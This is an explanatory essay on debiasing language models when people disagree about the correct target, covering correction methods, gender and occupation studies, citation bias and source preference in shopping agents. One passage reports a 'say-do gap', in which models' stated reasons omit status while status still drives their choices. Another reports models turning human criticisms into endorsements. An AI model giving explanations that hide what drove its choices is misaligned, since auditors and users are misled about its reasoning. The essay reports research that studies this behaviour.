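# Correcting model biases when no agreed standard of correct behaviour exists

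## Why correcting a bias requires a target

In machine learning, a bias is a systematic difference between what a model does and some standard for what it should do. Much of the recent research concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text piece by piece, drawing each piece according to learned probabilities. A model asked for academic references may keep returning papers that are already famous. One asked for news sources or laptops may favor a few sites or brands, and one that sorts job applicants may repeatedly rank the same kind of applicant first. Researchers can measure these leanings by asking a model the same question hundreds of times and counting the answers, and engineers can often shift them.

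To correct a bias, an engineer has to specify a target. If 20% of a model's answers have some feature and that seems too few, the right figure might be 30%, 50% or whatever a census shows. Sometimes everyone agrees on the target, but well-informed people disagree about it for many of the things that models now cite, recommend and rank, and no method of correction can settle who is right.

### Deviation from which standard?

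Danks and London (2017) complained in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that people used "bias" sometimes as a plain description and sometimes as an accusation, which kept debates from making progress. They returned to an older, neutral sense of the word, "deviation from a standard". Measuring a bias in this sense shows that a model deviates from a standard. Whether the deviation is wrong is a further question, and the answer depends on the standard.

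Standards come in several kinds. A statistical standard is a fact about a population, such as its true average. A legal standard is a written rule, such as a ban on using certain information in certain decisions. A moral standard is a norm about how people ought to fare or be treated. The same thing can meet one standard and fail another. In the US figures that Danks and London cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both numbers are far from women's share of the population, so both are statistical biases relative to it. Whether either is also a moral bias depends on what the distribution of jobs ought to be, which employment figures cannot show.

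Standards of correct behaviour sometimes conflict. Suppose the law forbids a decision-maker to use a characteristic that improves predictions. An algorithm that uses it deviates from the legal standard and one that ignores it deviates from the statistical standard, so no algorithm is unbiased by both. Danks and London also describe a case where a developer would want a statistical bias. A system that helps allocate health care will shape the future population, so its developers might train it on data that reflect the distribution they hope for rather than the current one. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) points out that even a faithful sample from a society with a history of discrimination can lead a system to decisions that are legally and morally biased.

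### Agreed, hard to measure, contested

If a model adds up invoices and its totals always come out slightly low, everyone can agree that it is biased, because the correct sum is the standard. Fixing it is an engineering problem. Standards that involve proportions can be just as uncontroversial. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked six models to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each, with the right answer spread evenly over positions A to D so that test-takers could not exploit a pattern. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, put the right answer at C 54.6% of the time and at A 4.5% of the time. GPT-4o put it at B 46.8% of the time. Nobody disputes that each position should have had about 25% of the right answers, so both models clearly failed.

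A different difficulty arises when people agree on the standard but cannot measure what it refers to. Danks and London imagine a trait that is relevant to job performance, raises no moral objection, and is very hard to observe. An algorithm that predicts performance should probably use the trait, but its makers have no data on it, only on gender, which correlates with it. Danks and London decline to say whether the makers may use gender as a proxy. A good test for the trait would remove the reason to use gender.

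Better measurement helps much less when the standard is contested, meaning that informed people disagree about it for reasons that more data would not remove. The example in Danks and London is a self-driving car that must distribute risk in an unavoidable crash. Some people think the car should minimise casualties and count every life equally, while others think it may give its own passengers extra weight. They would still disagree even if engineers knew the outcome of every possible swerve. Whichever rule the manufacturer adopts, somebody can correctly call the car biased by their own standard.

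The same problem arises when someone asks a language model for a hundred stories about a nurse and has to decide how many of the nurses should be men. One standard is to match employment statistics and another is to have equal numbers of men and women, and people have long disputed which is right. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, define a model as biased when its outputs deviate from whichever distribution the user wants. They tested how strongly models associate occupations with men or women. Chat-style models from the Llama and Qwen families showed no bias when measured against an equal split, but a notable bias when measured against US labour statistics. Whether these models need correcting therefore depends on which distribution someone chose as the target before the test.

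The same model can rank worst by one standard of unbiased behaviour and best by another. In *Different Bias Under Different Criteria*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2024) gave models ambiguous sentences in which "he" or "she" could refer to either of two workers, such as a secretary or a construction worker, and allowed "unknown" as an answer. They scored the answers against three ideas of an unbiased model: one that treats men and women alike, one that declines to guess, and one whose guesses follow the real make-up of each occupation. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had the worst score of all the models for treating men and women alike, and it almost never declined to guess. It also came closest to the real make-up of the occupations, with a score of 2.098 where 2 is a perfect match. Part of this conflict follows from arithmetic, as Ko and colleagues acknowledge, because if occupations differ in their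 share of women, a model whose guesses follow those shares cannot also guess the same way for "he" and "she".

Ko and colleagues asked 58 people to pick the least objectionable of several model answers. The choices followed real-world statistics fairly closely, and people picked "not sure" only about a quarter of the time. This is useful evidence, though the sample is small. It does not settle how models should behave, because the survey measured only which answers people found least objectionable. Someone who thinks models should not repeat the pattern of the labour market could accept all the survey's results and keep that view.

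Poibeau (2024), in *Bias, Subjectivity and Norm in Large Language Models*, makes the stronger argument that debiasing presupposes a norm, and that no such norm exists for opinions, tastes and preferences, so debiasing itself expresses a point of view. This seems right for contested standards but would go too far as a claim about all bias. The exam questions are a counterexample, and Poibeau himself wants developers to eliminate biases that break the law or cross ethical boundaries.

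### How a correction works

Suppose a model writes short biographies of scientists, and 20% of them are about women. To change this, a developer first defines the feature to count, here "the biography is about a woman", and measures how often it occurs. The developer then chooses a target distribution, which sets what percentage of biographies should be about women and what percentage about men, across many biographies. Finally, the developer calculates new probabilities that meet the target, adjusts the model to match them, and measures again on fresh prompts.

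Many sets of probabilities would meet a target of 50%. A model that alternated between one sentence about Marie Curie and one about Isaac Newton would do it, and would be useless. So the usual aim is to hit the target while changing as little else as possible. The solution has a compact form:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(λφ(x))

Here x is any text the model might write, and p(x) is the probability that the uncorrected model writes it. The feature φ(x) equals 1 if the text is about a woman and 0 otherwise. A positive value of λ makes biographies of women more common, a negative value makes them rarer, and zero changes nothing. The developer adjusts λ until the average of φ equals the target. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities must be rescaled after the multiplication so that they add up to one. The result, q(x), is the corrected probability of the text.

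Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) brought this formula to language models in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. The formula generalises the maximum entropy principle, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes published in 1957. "As little as possible" means that, of all the distributions that meet the target, q has the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it is the average of the logarithm of q(x)/p(x) over the texts that the corrected model writes, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

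With numbers, the example goes like this. At 20%, the odds that a biography is about a woman are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A target of 50% means odds of 1, so the correction multiplies the odds by 4, which makes λ the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. After rescaling, every biography of a woman becomes 2.5 times as likely as before and every biography of a man 0.625 times as likely. Among the women nothing shifts: if the model used to write about Curie three times as often as about the physicist Lise Meitner, it still does. The cost is

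0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.22 nats.

If the target is instead 30%, which might be the share of women in some scientific workforce, the odds go from 0.25 to about 0.43. The correction multiplies the odds by about 1.7 and shifts the distribution by about 0.03 nats. Both calculations are valid, because the formula takes the target as an input and has no term that ranks 50% above 30% or the reverse. A target of 10% would also work in the formula, though it would worsen the original imbalance, and it would shift the distribution by about 0.04 nats.

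The KL divergence shows how much a correction changes the model, which matters because large changes can damage fluency and variety, but it doesn't show whether the change is a good one. If we chose a target of 30% because it changes the model less, the same reasoning would lead us to leave the model at its current 20%, where the divergence is zero.

Khalifa and colleagues tested the method on a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that they had trained further on Wikipedia biographies. To find λ, they drew a large sample of texts from the model, gave each text the weight exp(λφ(x)), and adjusted λ until the weighted average matched the target. The formula can only score finished texts, so they trained a new model to imitate the corrected probabilities. The share of biographies about women rose from 7.4% in the original model to 36.7% in the new one, against a target of 50%.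 The shortfall comes mostly from the imitation step, and later methods have narrowed gaps of this kind.

The targets in a second experiment were 40% of biographies in science, 40% in art, and 10% each in business and sports. Science rose from 1.5% to 20.1%, and sports fell from 19.5% to 11.9%. Training moved the model toward these targets even though they were chosen to test the method and not to match the real proportion of scientists among notable people.

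### One set of models, two targets

Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) give the most direct demonstration that correction works equally well toward rival standards. In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, they trained separate copies of four small open models toward two targets for gender in British and American occupations. The census target was for the share of men and women in the answers to match official employment statistics, while the equal target was an even split in every occupation.

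The method adds steering tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for each gender. A token is a unit of text, and the model learns to emit one of these tokens before its answer as a label for what follows. Training minimizes two losses, or penalties. The first uses KL divergence to measure how far the probabilities of the steering tokens are from the target, whereas in the biography example KL measured the distance from the original model. American construction and extraction jobs are about 96% male, so this loss pushes the probability of the "male" token toward 0.96 under the census target and toward 0.5 under the equal target. The second loss, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), uses single examples marked desirable or undesirable to teach the model to write an answer that fits the token it has just emitted. When someone uses the model, the software draws a steering token at random according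 to the learned probabilities, and the model writes the rest.

Jiang and colleagues gave each model 100 differently worded prompts about each occupation and measured the error as the average gap between the shares in its answers and the target shares. An error of 0.132 means that the shares were off by about 13 percentage points on average. Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the following errors on the British occupations.

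| Method | Error against census shares | Error against equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.132 | 0.308 |
| Proportions stated in the prompt | 0.209 | 0.331 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on examples in the target proportions | 0.144 | 0.080 |
| Direct Preference Optimization | 0.193 | 0.500 |
| Steering tokens with both losses | 0.093 | 0.046 |

The top row shows two different amounts of bias for the same model and the same set of answers. The bottom row shows that the same method reduces the error against either standard. The researchers changed only the set of proportions they fed in between the two columns, and they say that the choice of target must depend on the application.

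Direct Preference Optimization is a common way of training chatbots, in which the model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. Against the equal target, its error in the table is 0.500 on all four models, the highest possible with two genders, which means that for each occupation the model gave the same gender every time. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the method's tendency to favour a single best answer, which is a problem when the goal is a mixture.

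These successes came from prompts that asked directly for the gender of a worker, such as a nurse. When the researchers asked for a story about a day in the worker's life, the gender error did not improve. For the same Qwen model and British occupations, it went from 0.26 to 0.27 against census shares and stayed at 0.34 against equal shares. Training did change the emotional tone of the stories. Even with direct questions, the gain was uneven, since a smaller Qwen model's error against American census shares barely fell (0.159 before, 0.158 after).

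How bias is measured also matters. Jiang and colleagues found that uncorrected models were closer to census shares than to equal shares, while Shrestha and Srinivasan found the opposite, even though both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B. Jiang and colleagues counted finished answers, while Shrestha and Srinivasan compared the probabilities the model assigned to whole sentences containing male words and to those containing female words. So a developer who has chosen a target still has to decide which behaviour should match it.

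### Where to intervene

Developers can apply a correction in four places. They can change the training, as Khalifa and Jiang and their colleagues did, which requires access to the model's internal weights. They can change the activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it runs, by shifting them in a chosen direction, which researchers have also tried on recommender systems. They can change the prompt. Or they can leave the model alone and re-rank, which means reordering a list of candidate answers, for example so that lesser-known papers fill three of the top ten places.

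Writing the target proportions into the prompt takes the least work of these methods, but it often backfires. It raised the error in 15 of the 24 comparisons that Jiang and colleagues ran. Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they gave six models US census shares and asked for descriptions of people, one per request. Of the people GPT-4o described, 75% were men, against a stated target of 49.5%, and none were Hispanic, against a target of 20%. Of those Llama-4 Scout described, 97.2% were women. The model handles each request separately, so it can't adjust for its earlier answers and defaults to the most likely answer.

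Prompts that supply a procedure do far better. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, told models to write out a random string and then compute the choice from it, for instance by summing the characters' numerical codes and taking a remainder. On a choice between two options with unequal stated odds, this cut GPT-4o's deviation from the target by 92%. However, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, found that all six models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, overused certain characters in these strings. Their remedy is to have the model write two strings and compare them position by position, noting a 1 wherever the character in the first string has the higher code and a 0 otherwise. The overuse affects both strings alike, so it largely cancels out. This method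 came closest to the target in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution. A model that can run code can simply call an ordinary random number generator.

Correction methods are improving, and they already work well for simple choices with stated odds. But they all need a target set from outside. Training needs target shares, an activation push needs a strength, a prompt needs odds, and a re-ranker needs a rule for who gets the top places.

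### What to do without an agreed target

When people cannot agree on a target, developers have several options. They can choose one standard, defend it publicly, and correct the model to it. They can set a default and let people override it. They can let each user set the norm, either by stating it or through past choices. They can disclose the bias to whoever receives an answer, at the moment they use it. Or they can leave the bias in place and document it in a published record for auditors, the public, and the companies that deploy the model.

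## Citation: how the verdict depends on the standard

Scholarly citations serve several purposes. Readers follow them to check a claim or find related work. Authors use them to credit earlier researchers, support an argument or mark a disagreement. Universities and funders count them when judging papers and people. Researchers increasingly use language models to suggest references and draft literature reviews. Studies that test these models reach different verdicts, partly because they use different standards for good citation.

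Most of them discuss the Matthew effect in some form. The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the name in 1968, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about those who have much receiving more. He meant that eminent scientists get more recognition than little-known ones for comparable work. In 1976 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, developed a version for papers. If a paper's chance of gaining its next citation is proportional to the number it already has, a paper with 100 citations gains new ones ten times as fast as a paper with 10, whatever their merits. A language model could strengthen this effect, because famous papers appear more often in its training text and so it recalls them more easily.

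Suppose there are 100 suitable papers on a topic, and 10 of them are famous. Researchers who review the topic give the famous ten 45% of their citations, and a model gives them 30%. Most real models cite famous work more than people do, but this example assumes the reverse so that the two standards require opposite changes. If the model should cite as people do, its share should rise to 45%, but if every suitable paper should have the same chance, it should fall to 10%. In the formula of Khalifa and colleagues, λ would be about 0.65 for the increase and −1.35 for the decrease.

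Those are two of the standards in use. A model could also ignore status, give groups of authors their share of citations, or choose each citation to suit its purpose.

### Matching human practice

A model that met this standard perfectly would produce reference lists with the same mix of famous and obscure, old and new, supportive and critical works as the lists researchers write. An author might want this so a draft looks normal to reviewers. The standard is also convenient for evaluators because the human lists already exist.

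In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) blanked out the citations in the introductions of 166 machine-learning papers that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, then asked the model to fill them in from memory. About 64% of its suggestions were real papers. The median real suggestion had 1,326 more citations than the median work that humans had cited, and the gap remained after controlling for year, venue, title length and number of authors.

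Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, ran a larger test in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* They gave GPT-4o the title, authors, venue, year and abstract of each of 10,000 papers from across the sciences and humanities, and asked for as many references as the original had, 274,951 in all. About 90% of the suggested references that existed were among the 10% most cited papers of their field and year. Over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the rate among the original references. Yet the suggestions matched the papers' subject matter about as closely as the original references did, and they included fewer self-citations.

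Fewer than half of GPT-4o's suggestions existed. Part of the citation gap probably arises because the model gets famous titles right more often, so obscure ones drop out of the count. This can't explain the whole gap, because it remained when the researchers compared the suggestions that existed with an equal number of the most cited works from each human list.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, compared individual citation sentences written by people and by models. They took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language technology and hid every sentence that contained a citation, nearly 64,000 in all. Six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, received the sentences on either side, the section heading, some details of the paper and the number of works cited. Each model then wrote a replacement sentence and named real papers to cite in it. A separate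 model labelled every human-written and machine-written sentence as drawing support from the cited work, contrasting with it, or only mentioning it.

The models cited works 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as the ones people chose for the same kind of citation. The gap was widest for supporting citations and much smaller for contrasting ones, where two models chose works slightly less cited than the human choices. The models were also less critical. Contrasting citations made up 19% of people's citations and between 10.7% and 17.2% of the models'. When a model replaced a contrasting sentence written by a person, it kept the contrast in only 35 to 51% of cases and turned the criticism into support in 12 to 31%. Support turned into criticism in 4 to 8% of cases. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search left its less critical tone essentially unchanged. The labelling model agreed only moderately well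 with human annotators, but a second labelling model found even fewer contrasting citations, so the direction of the result looks reliable.

Liu and colleagues also built a network of 2.1 million researchers, linking any two who had published together between 2015 and 2024. Among the citations they could trace, 7 to 10% of those chosen by people were to the writer's own work or a direct co-author's, compared with 0.5 to 1.6% of those chosen by the models. They could trace only about a quarter of the human citations, mostly those involving active researchers. They call the overall result "double-edged" because the models may bring in work from outside a writer's circle but also weaken criticism and favour famous papers.

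If the standard is matching people, though, the models cite the writer's friends too rarely, and a correction would have to add self-citations and references to close colleagues. Few people would ask for that. But anyone who wants a model to copy researchers' criticism and not their loyalty to colleagues is using another standard to choose which human habits to copy. The same goes for fame, since human reference lists are themselves a product of the Matthew effect and a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce it in full.

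"Matching" also depends on which property one compares. In *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, Mobini, Holst and colleagues compared GPT-4o's reference lists for 10,000 papers with the human ones. The two kinds of list formed similar networks of papers citing one another, but differed in the content of the titles and abstracts.

The verdict also depends on which papers the models' choices are compared with. In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 for 50 important papers in each of four areas of AI. They compared the answers with a list that experts had drawn up partly by citation count. The models' papers were less cited on average, but almost any selection would be when compared with the most celebrated papers in a field. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) instead used the typical paper in the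 fields concerned, which has 50 to 100 citations. The median real reference from the ten models in that audit had between 359 and 1,133, depending on the model.

Measured against typical papers, even a perfect imitator of human researchers would look biased. Suppose researchers make 1,000 citations to the 100 papers in the invented example. Each famous paper then has 45 citations and each of the others about 6. The typical paper has 6, but the average citation goes to a paper with

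0.45 · 45 + 0.55 · 6.1 ≈ 24.

The papers people cite have about four times as many citations as the typical paper, because heavily cited papers are by definition the ones people cite most. Naser's figures show that models favour famous work, but not how much more they favour it than people do. The two studies by Algaba and colleagues measured that difference.

### Ignoring status when the content is the same

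Under this standard, a recommendation should stay the same when only the marks of a paper's standing change (its journal or conference, its citation count, and its authors' reputations and employers). The standard does not set a target distribution of citations. If the famous papers in the invented example still got 30% of the citations with every such mark removed, the model would already fully meet the standard. If they got 24%, that would be the correct share.

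A little-known junior researcher might well want this, and so might anyone who thinks reviewers should judge papers without seeing who wrote them. It also suits a reader who just wants the paper that answers a narrow technical question.

Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, tested eight models. They wrote 250 research questions in computer science, gave the models ten candidate papers for each, and asked which paper best addressed the question. Each candidate came with its title, its abstract and data on its status: its venue, its citation count, and its authors' affiliations and h-indices (an h-index of 20 means 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). The researchers then swapped the status data between high- and low-status papers and asked again. 39.2% of the recommendations changed, even though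 the titles and abstracts stayed the same. The rate ranged from 22.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

Some of the changes in the models' picks are probably noise, because the models ran at their default settings, which usually leave some randomness in the answers. But noise does not explain why high-status papers, which made up 30% of the candidates, received 52.1% of the recommendations when shown with their true data and only 32.5% when shown with low-status data.

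In a further test, the researchers gave a middling paper an elite venue, elite affiliations and inflated counts. This changed 21.7% of recommendations, and 68.2% of the changes went to a paper with higher status. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the inflated papers slightly less often than expected by chance, while Qwen 2.5 7B picked them 1.43 times as often as expected.

Jinadu and colleagues also tried instructing the models to ignore prestige. The mild instruction was to judge only the technical contribution and disregard fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts. The strong one, labelled critical, was to ignore all signs of prestige and judge only by the abstract. The table gives the averages over all eight models.

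| Instruction | Explanations that mention status | Recommendations that change when status data are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Mild | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Strong | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The strong instruction removed less than a third of the problem, but an auditor who read only the models' explanations would conclude that it had removed about three-quarters. Status largely disappears from the reasons a model gives but still affects its choice, which Jinadu and colleagues call a "say-do gap". Checking a correction by asking the model why it chose a paper can therefore make the correction look more effective than it is.

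The mild instruction made matters worse in the three most capable models, raising the share of changed recommendations from 21.2% to 26.0% in GPT-5.4, from 27.6% to 32.0% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 26.4% to 28.8% in Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of these increases is statistically significant alone, but the three together are. Neither instruction did much to reduce the effect of inflated status, which changed 21.8% of recommendations without any instruction and 21.0% with the strong one.

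So models respond to status, and asking them not to is a weak remedy. Whether they should is harder to say. An abstract gives little evidence that a paper's claims are sound. Acceptance at a selective conference at least means that reviewers read the whole paper, and a large number of citations suggests that other researchers found something they could use. If status predicts quality among papers whose abstracts look equally good, then a model that ignores it will recommend worse papers on average. In the experiment the status data were false, so following them could not help, but the models could not detect this. The results therefore show that models use status, but not that using it is a mistake.

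Jinadu and colleagues call the sensitivity a bias because the request was for relevance and the model did not disclose that it had used another criterion. They say it would not be a bias if the user had asked for highly cited work. That seems reasonable for the question they posed, but the verdict is less clear for a request a student might type, such as "what should I read on this?", where most people would want something both relevant and trustworthy. Status here is a proxy, like gender in Danks and London's hiring example, and an easy, reliable test of a paper's soundness would remove most of the reason to use it.

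### Giving groups of authors their share

Some standards concern authors rather than papers. Under these standards, a perfect model would cite men and women, or researchers from rich and poor countries, at equal rates or in proportion to some population. People who want this are usually thinking of past inequality. Women's papers receive fewer citations than men's in many fields, and the under-recognition of women in science is known as the Matilda effect. Models that learn from a skewed record may continue the skew.

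*Who Gets Cited?* (Jiangen He, 2026) tested this with invented names. The study took 660 papers from 22 fields and drew candidate references from each paper's own bibliography. It replaced the real authors' names with obviously male or female ones, so that the same reference appeared under men's names in some lists and women's in others. Four models then chose the ten most relevant references from lists of 20, 30 or 48.

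GPT-4o favoured men's names whenever the lists were uneven, even when men were in the minority. It selected references under men's names in mostly female lists about 9% more often than the same references under women's names in mostly male lists. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku tended to favour whichever gender made up most of the list. In evenly split lists, no model showed a significant preference. Instructing the models to treat all authors neutrally helped only slightly, and it strengthened the preference for the majority when women were the majority. He points out that authorship often matters when people select references, which complicates the obvious remedy of hiding the names.

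Tian and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. They asked their three models for important papers and for 50 important scholars in each area, then compared the scholars with those on an expert list. They found no significant difference in gender, race or country, though the lists were so short that only a fairly large difference would have shown up. But they got this result mainly because the expert list they used as the standard was mostly men, as were the models' lists.

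GPT-4o leaned towards men's names in He's experiment but passed the test set by Tian and colleagues. These results are compatible because He's experiment tested whether a name changes the choice when the work is the same, while Tian and colleagues tested whether the resulting list has the same make-up as the field's recognised leaders. An evaluator who wanted as many women as men on the list would have failed GPT-4o on the same data that Tian and colleagues used.

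Anyone who adopts a group standard has to choose each group's target share of citations. Suppose women wrote 20 of the 100 suitable papers on a topic. Proportional citing would give those papers 20% of the citations. An equal split would give them 50%, so each paper by a woman would need four times as many citations as each paper by a man. Basing the target on the share of women among new PhDs, or in the population, would change it again. Anyone using a group standard also has to decide which groups count, because a list balanced by gender can still consist entirely of work from a handful of rich universities.

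A more basic objection to group shares is that a work should be cited for what it contains. Defenders can reply that citations have never depended purely on content. Men cite their own work more than women cite theirs, for example, and authors tend to cite others of their own gender. On this view, a target corrects an error already in the record. This is a good argument for removing the effect of names, which He measured, but a weaker one for a fixed share, since the size of the past error is uncertain and differs between fields.

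None of this determines how often the model in the invented example should cite the ten famous papers. If women wrote the same proportion of the famous papers as of the others, the model could give the famous papers 45%, 30% or 10% of its citations and meet a gender standard in each case.

### Choosing as an indifferent selector would

An indifferent selector gives every candidate the same chance. This standard gives the 10% in the invented example. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it as the baseline in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, comparing each model's choices with random draws of the same number of papers from the same list. Its advantage is that it requires no knowledge of how people cite or how good each paper is.

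Someone who worries that science pays attention to too few papers, or a researcher whose good paper has gone unnoticed, could want a model to spread its citations more evenly. If several works would support a sentence equally well, there is a case for sharing the credit among them, and always citing the same one is hard to justify.

A lottery would be an absurd target for all citing, though, because papers differ in relevance. In a study of 10,000 papers, Algaba and colleagues gave each paper, for comparison, the reference list of another paper from the same field. These borrowed lists fitted the paper's subject far worse than either GPT-4o's suggestions or the true references did. The target therefore depends on who draws up the list of candidates and how strictly, and the lottery looks neutral only because that person has already judged quality and relevance. If 10 of 100 candidates are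 famous, the target share for famous papers is 10%. If an editor removes the 50 weakest candidates and all the famous papers survive, the target rises to 20%.

Indifference is therefore more useful as a baseline than as a goal. A departure from it shows that a model favours some candidates over others, but not whether those preferences are good. A model that always chose the soundest paper would also differ greatly from the lottery.

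### Serving the citation's purpose

One can also judge each citation by whether it serves its purpose in the sentence, regardless of the resulting proportions. A perfect model would cite the paper that first presented an idea when the sentence gives credit, and the most serious opposing paper when it reports a disagreement. Most researchers would probably say they want something like this from a reference.

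Researchers already cite different works for different purposes. In the study by Liu and colleagues, works cited for contrast were more recent and had about 322 citations, compared with 583 for works cited as support and 670 for background mentions. So no single share of famous papers is correct for every purpose. In the invented example, 45% might be too low for a history of the field, and 10% might be too high for a search for neglected alternatives.

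The standard also changes which faults look serious. A reader who wants evidence for a claim may lose nothing when a model replaces an obscure supporting paper with a famous one that shows the same thing, though the obscure author loses credit. When a model turns a criticism into an endorsement, the reader is misled about who disagrees with whom, which is a fault even if every cited paper is real and relevant. For this reader, the lack of criticism that Liu and colleagues found is a bigger problem than the preference for famous work.

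Which sentences need a citation also depends on purpose. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which should have a citation. People most often chose medical statements. Eleven models chose between the same pairs, and most of them picked sentences that Wikipedia's editors had marked "citation needed" up to 27% more often than people did. They picked sentences with numbers up to 23% less often, though GPT-5 was within 1% of the human rate. The models seem to have learned the habits of Wikipedia's editors, who may or may not be better judges than the people surveyed.

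Ando and Harada then used Direct Preference Optimization to train five open models on the human choices. Agreement with people rose by 9 to 12% in three of them and fell slightly in the other two. Before training, the best of the eleven models agreed with people about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only one person judged each pair, so the 63% reflects both the models' errors and disagreement among people, and these data can't show how high the best possible score would be.

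Scholars have never agreed on what citations are for, which is the deeper problem with this standard. One tradition holds that they acknowledge intellectual debts. Another, which goes back to the sociologist Nigel Gilbert in 1977, treats them as tools of persuasion. A famous reference is often more persuasive, because readers recognise and trust it, but acknowledging a debt means citing whatever the author relied on. A model that fills a gap in a finished draft cannot meet the standard of acknowledging debts, because the author had not used the work it adds.

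### Which disagreements more data could settle

Several of these disputes depend partly on facts that researchers could collect. The case for using status assumes that it predicts quality among papers with equally good abstracts. Researchers could test this by having experts read the full papers without names or venues, or by checking which results later held up. If status added nothing, there would be little reason to use it as a guide to quality. If it added a lot, people who want models to ignore it would at least know how much less accurately the models would judge quality without it.

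A similar test could help explain Liu and colleagues' finding about citations of co-authors. Researchers may cite their co-authors out of loyalty, or because they know that work best and it is the closest to their own. Independent experts could rate the human reference and the model's reference for the same sentence without knowing which was which. If the experts usually preferred the co-authors' papers, citing one's own circle would look less like favouritism, and the models' tendency to cite more widely would look less like an improvement. The ratings would also show whether the famous papers that models tend to cite are worse choices or just better known.

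Other gaps are simpler to fill. Repeating identical questions would show how many of the changed recommendations (39.2%) were noise. He's experiment is worth repeating on current models, since GPT-4o is now several generations old. The names and status experiments both supplied the candidates in the prompt, and a model that searches for papers itself might behave differently.

Even if all this work were done and everyone accepted the results, people could still disagree about which paper to cite. Suppose two equally good papers support a sentence, one with 2,000 citations and the other with 12. Some people would want the model to cite the famous one because readers would recognize it immediately. Others would want the obscure one because its authors need the credit more, and a third group would want the model to choose at random. They would all agree about the quality of both papers and the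 likely effect of each choice, but disagree about how much a citation should serve the reader and how much the author. The same question underlies the dispute over group shares.

How much that question matters depends a good deal on institutions. If hiring committees and funders stopped counting citations, an author would lose much less when a model cites a famous substitute. The argument for group shares would then weaken, while the argument for accurate and suitably critical citation would not change. But a company that trains language models has no power over hiring committees and has to decide how its model should cite while they still count citations.

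## Recommendation and ranking: when a preference counts as a bias

Language models increasingly work as agents that search the web and choose from the results on a user's behalf. Someone who asks an agent for a waterproof jacket under $80 may find that most of its suggestions come from Amazon. The agent may simply favour a familiar name. It may also be using the name as evidence about things a buyer cares about but the listing leaves out, such as whether the jacket will arrive on time.

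Suppose two shops list jackets as waterproof, and such descriptions are true 95% of the time at one shop and 80% at the other. A buyer with no other information should choose the more accurate shop. The buyer could even be justified in choosing a jacket there with a slightly worse description, because one in five claims at the other shop is false.

The source is a proxy here, as a paper's status can be. Favouring it is sound when it predicts something the user wants and cannot see in the listing, and an error when it predicts nothing useful or only facts the user already has.

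### Measuring a preference for a source

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agent models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and several smaller open models. Each agent searched the live web, received up to ten results, each with a title, a short excerpt and a web address, and picked every result worth showing to the user. It could not open the pages.

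A source might win often because its items are better or because they appear higher in the list, so Song and colleagues controlled for both. A separate language model, which was not told the sources, checked each result against the user's requirements, such as colour or price limit. It agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The researchers then paired items from different sources that met exactly the same requirements. They also reran each list with the order shifted until every item had appeared once in every position. This let them compare how an agent treated, for example, the Amazon and Walmart items when each was in third place.

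In each comparison the agent picks only one of the items, or it picks both or neither, which counts as a tie. Simple win rates would flatter a source that mostly met weak opponents, so the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate competitors from head-to-head results. It gives each source a rating β. When sources a and b meet, the probabilities of a win for a, a win for b and a tie are in the proportions

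exp(β_a) : exp(β_b) : ν · exp((β_a + β_b)/2),

where ν sets how common ties are. The average rating is zero, and the preference score τ compares a source with that average:

τ = (exp(β) − 1) / (exp(β) + 1 + ν · exp(β/2)).

For example, if ν is 2, a rating of 0.5 gives a τ of about 0.12, so the agent would pick that source's items about 12 percentage points more often than items from an average source that meet the same requirements.

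Every model preferred some sources and avoided others in all three kinds of search. All 12 preferred Walmart, by 11 to 25 points, but only two showed a clear preference for Target, a similar shop. Ten preferred Booking.com, while six avoided its competitor Expedia. The models mostly agreed. Of the 12 sources that appeared most often, Amazon and eBay were the only ones that some models preferred and another avoided.

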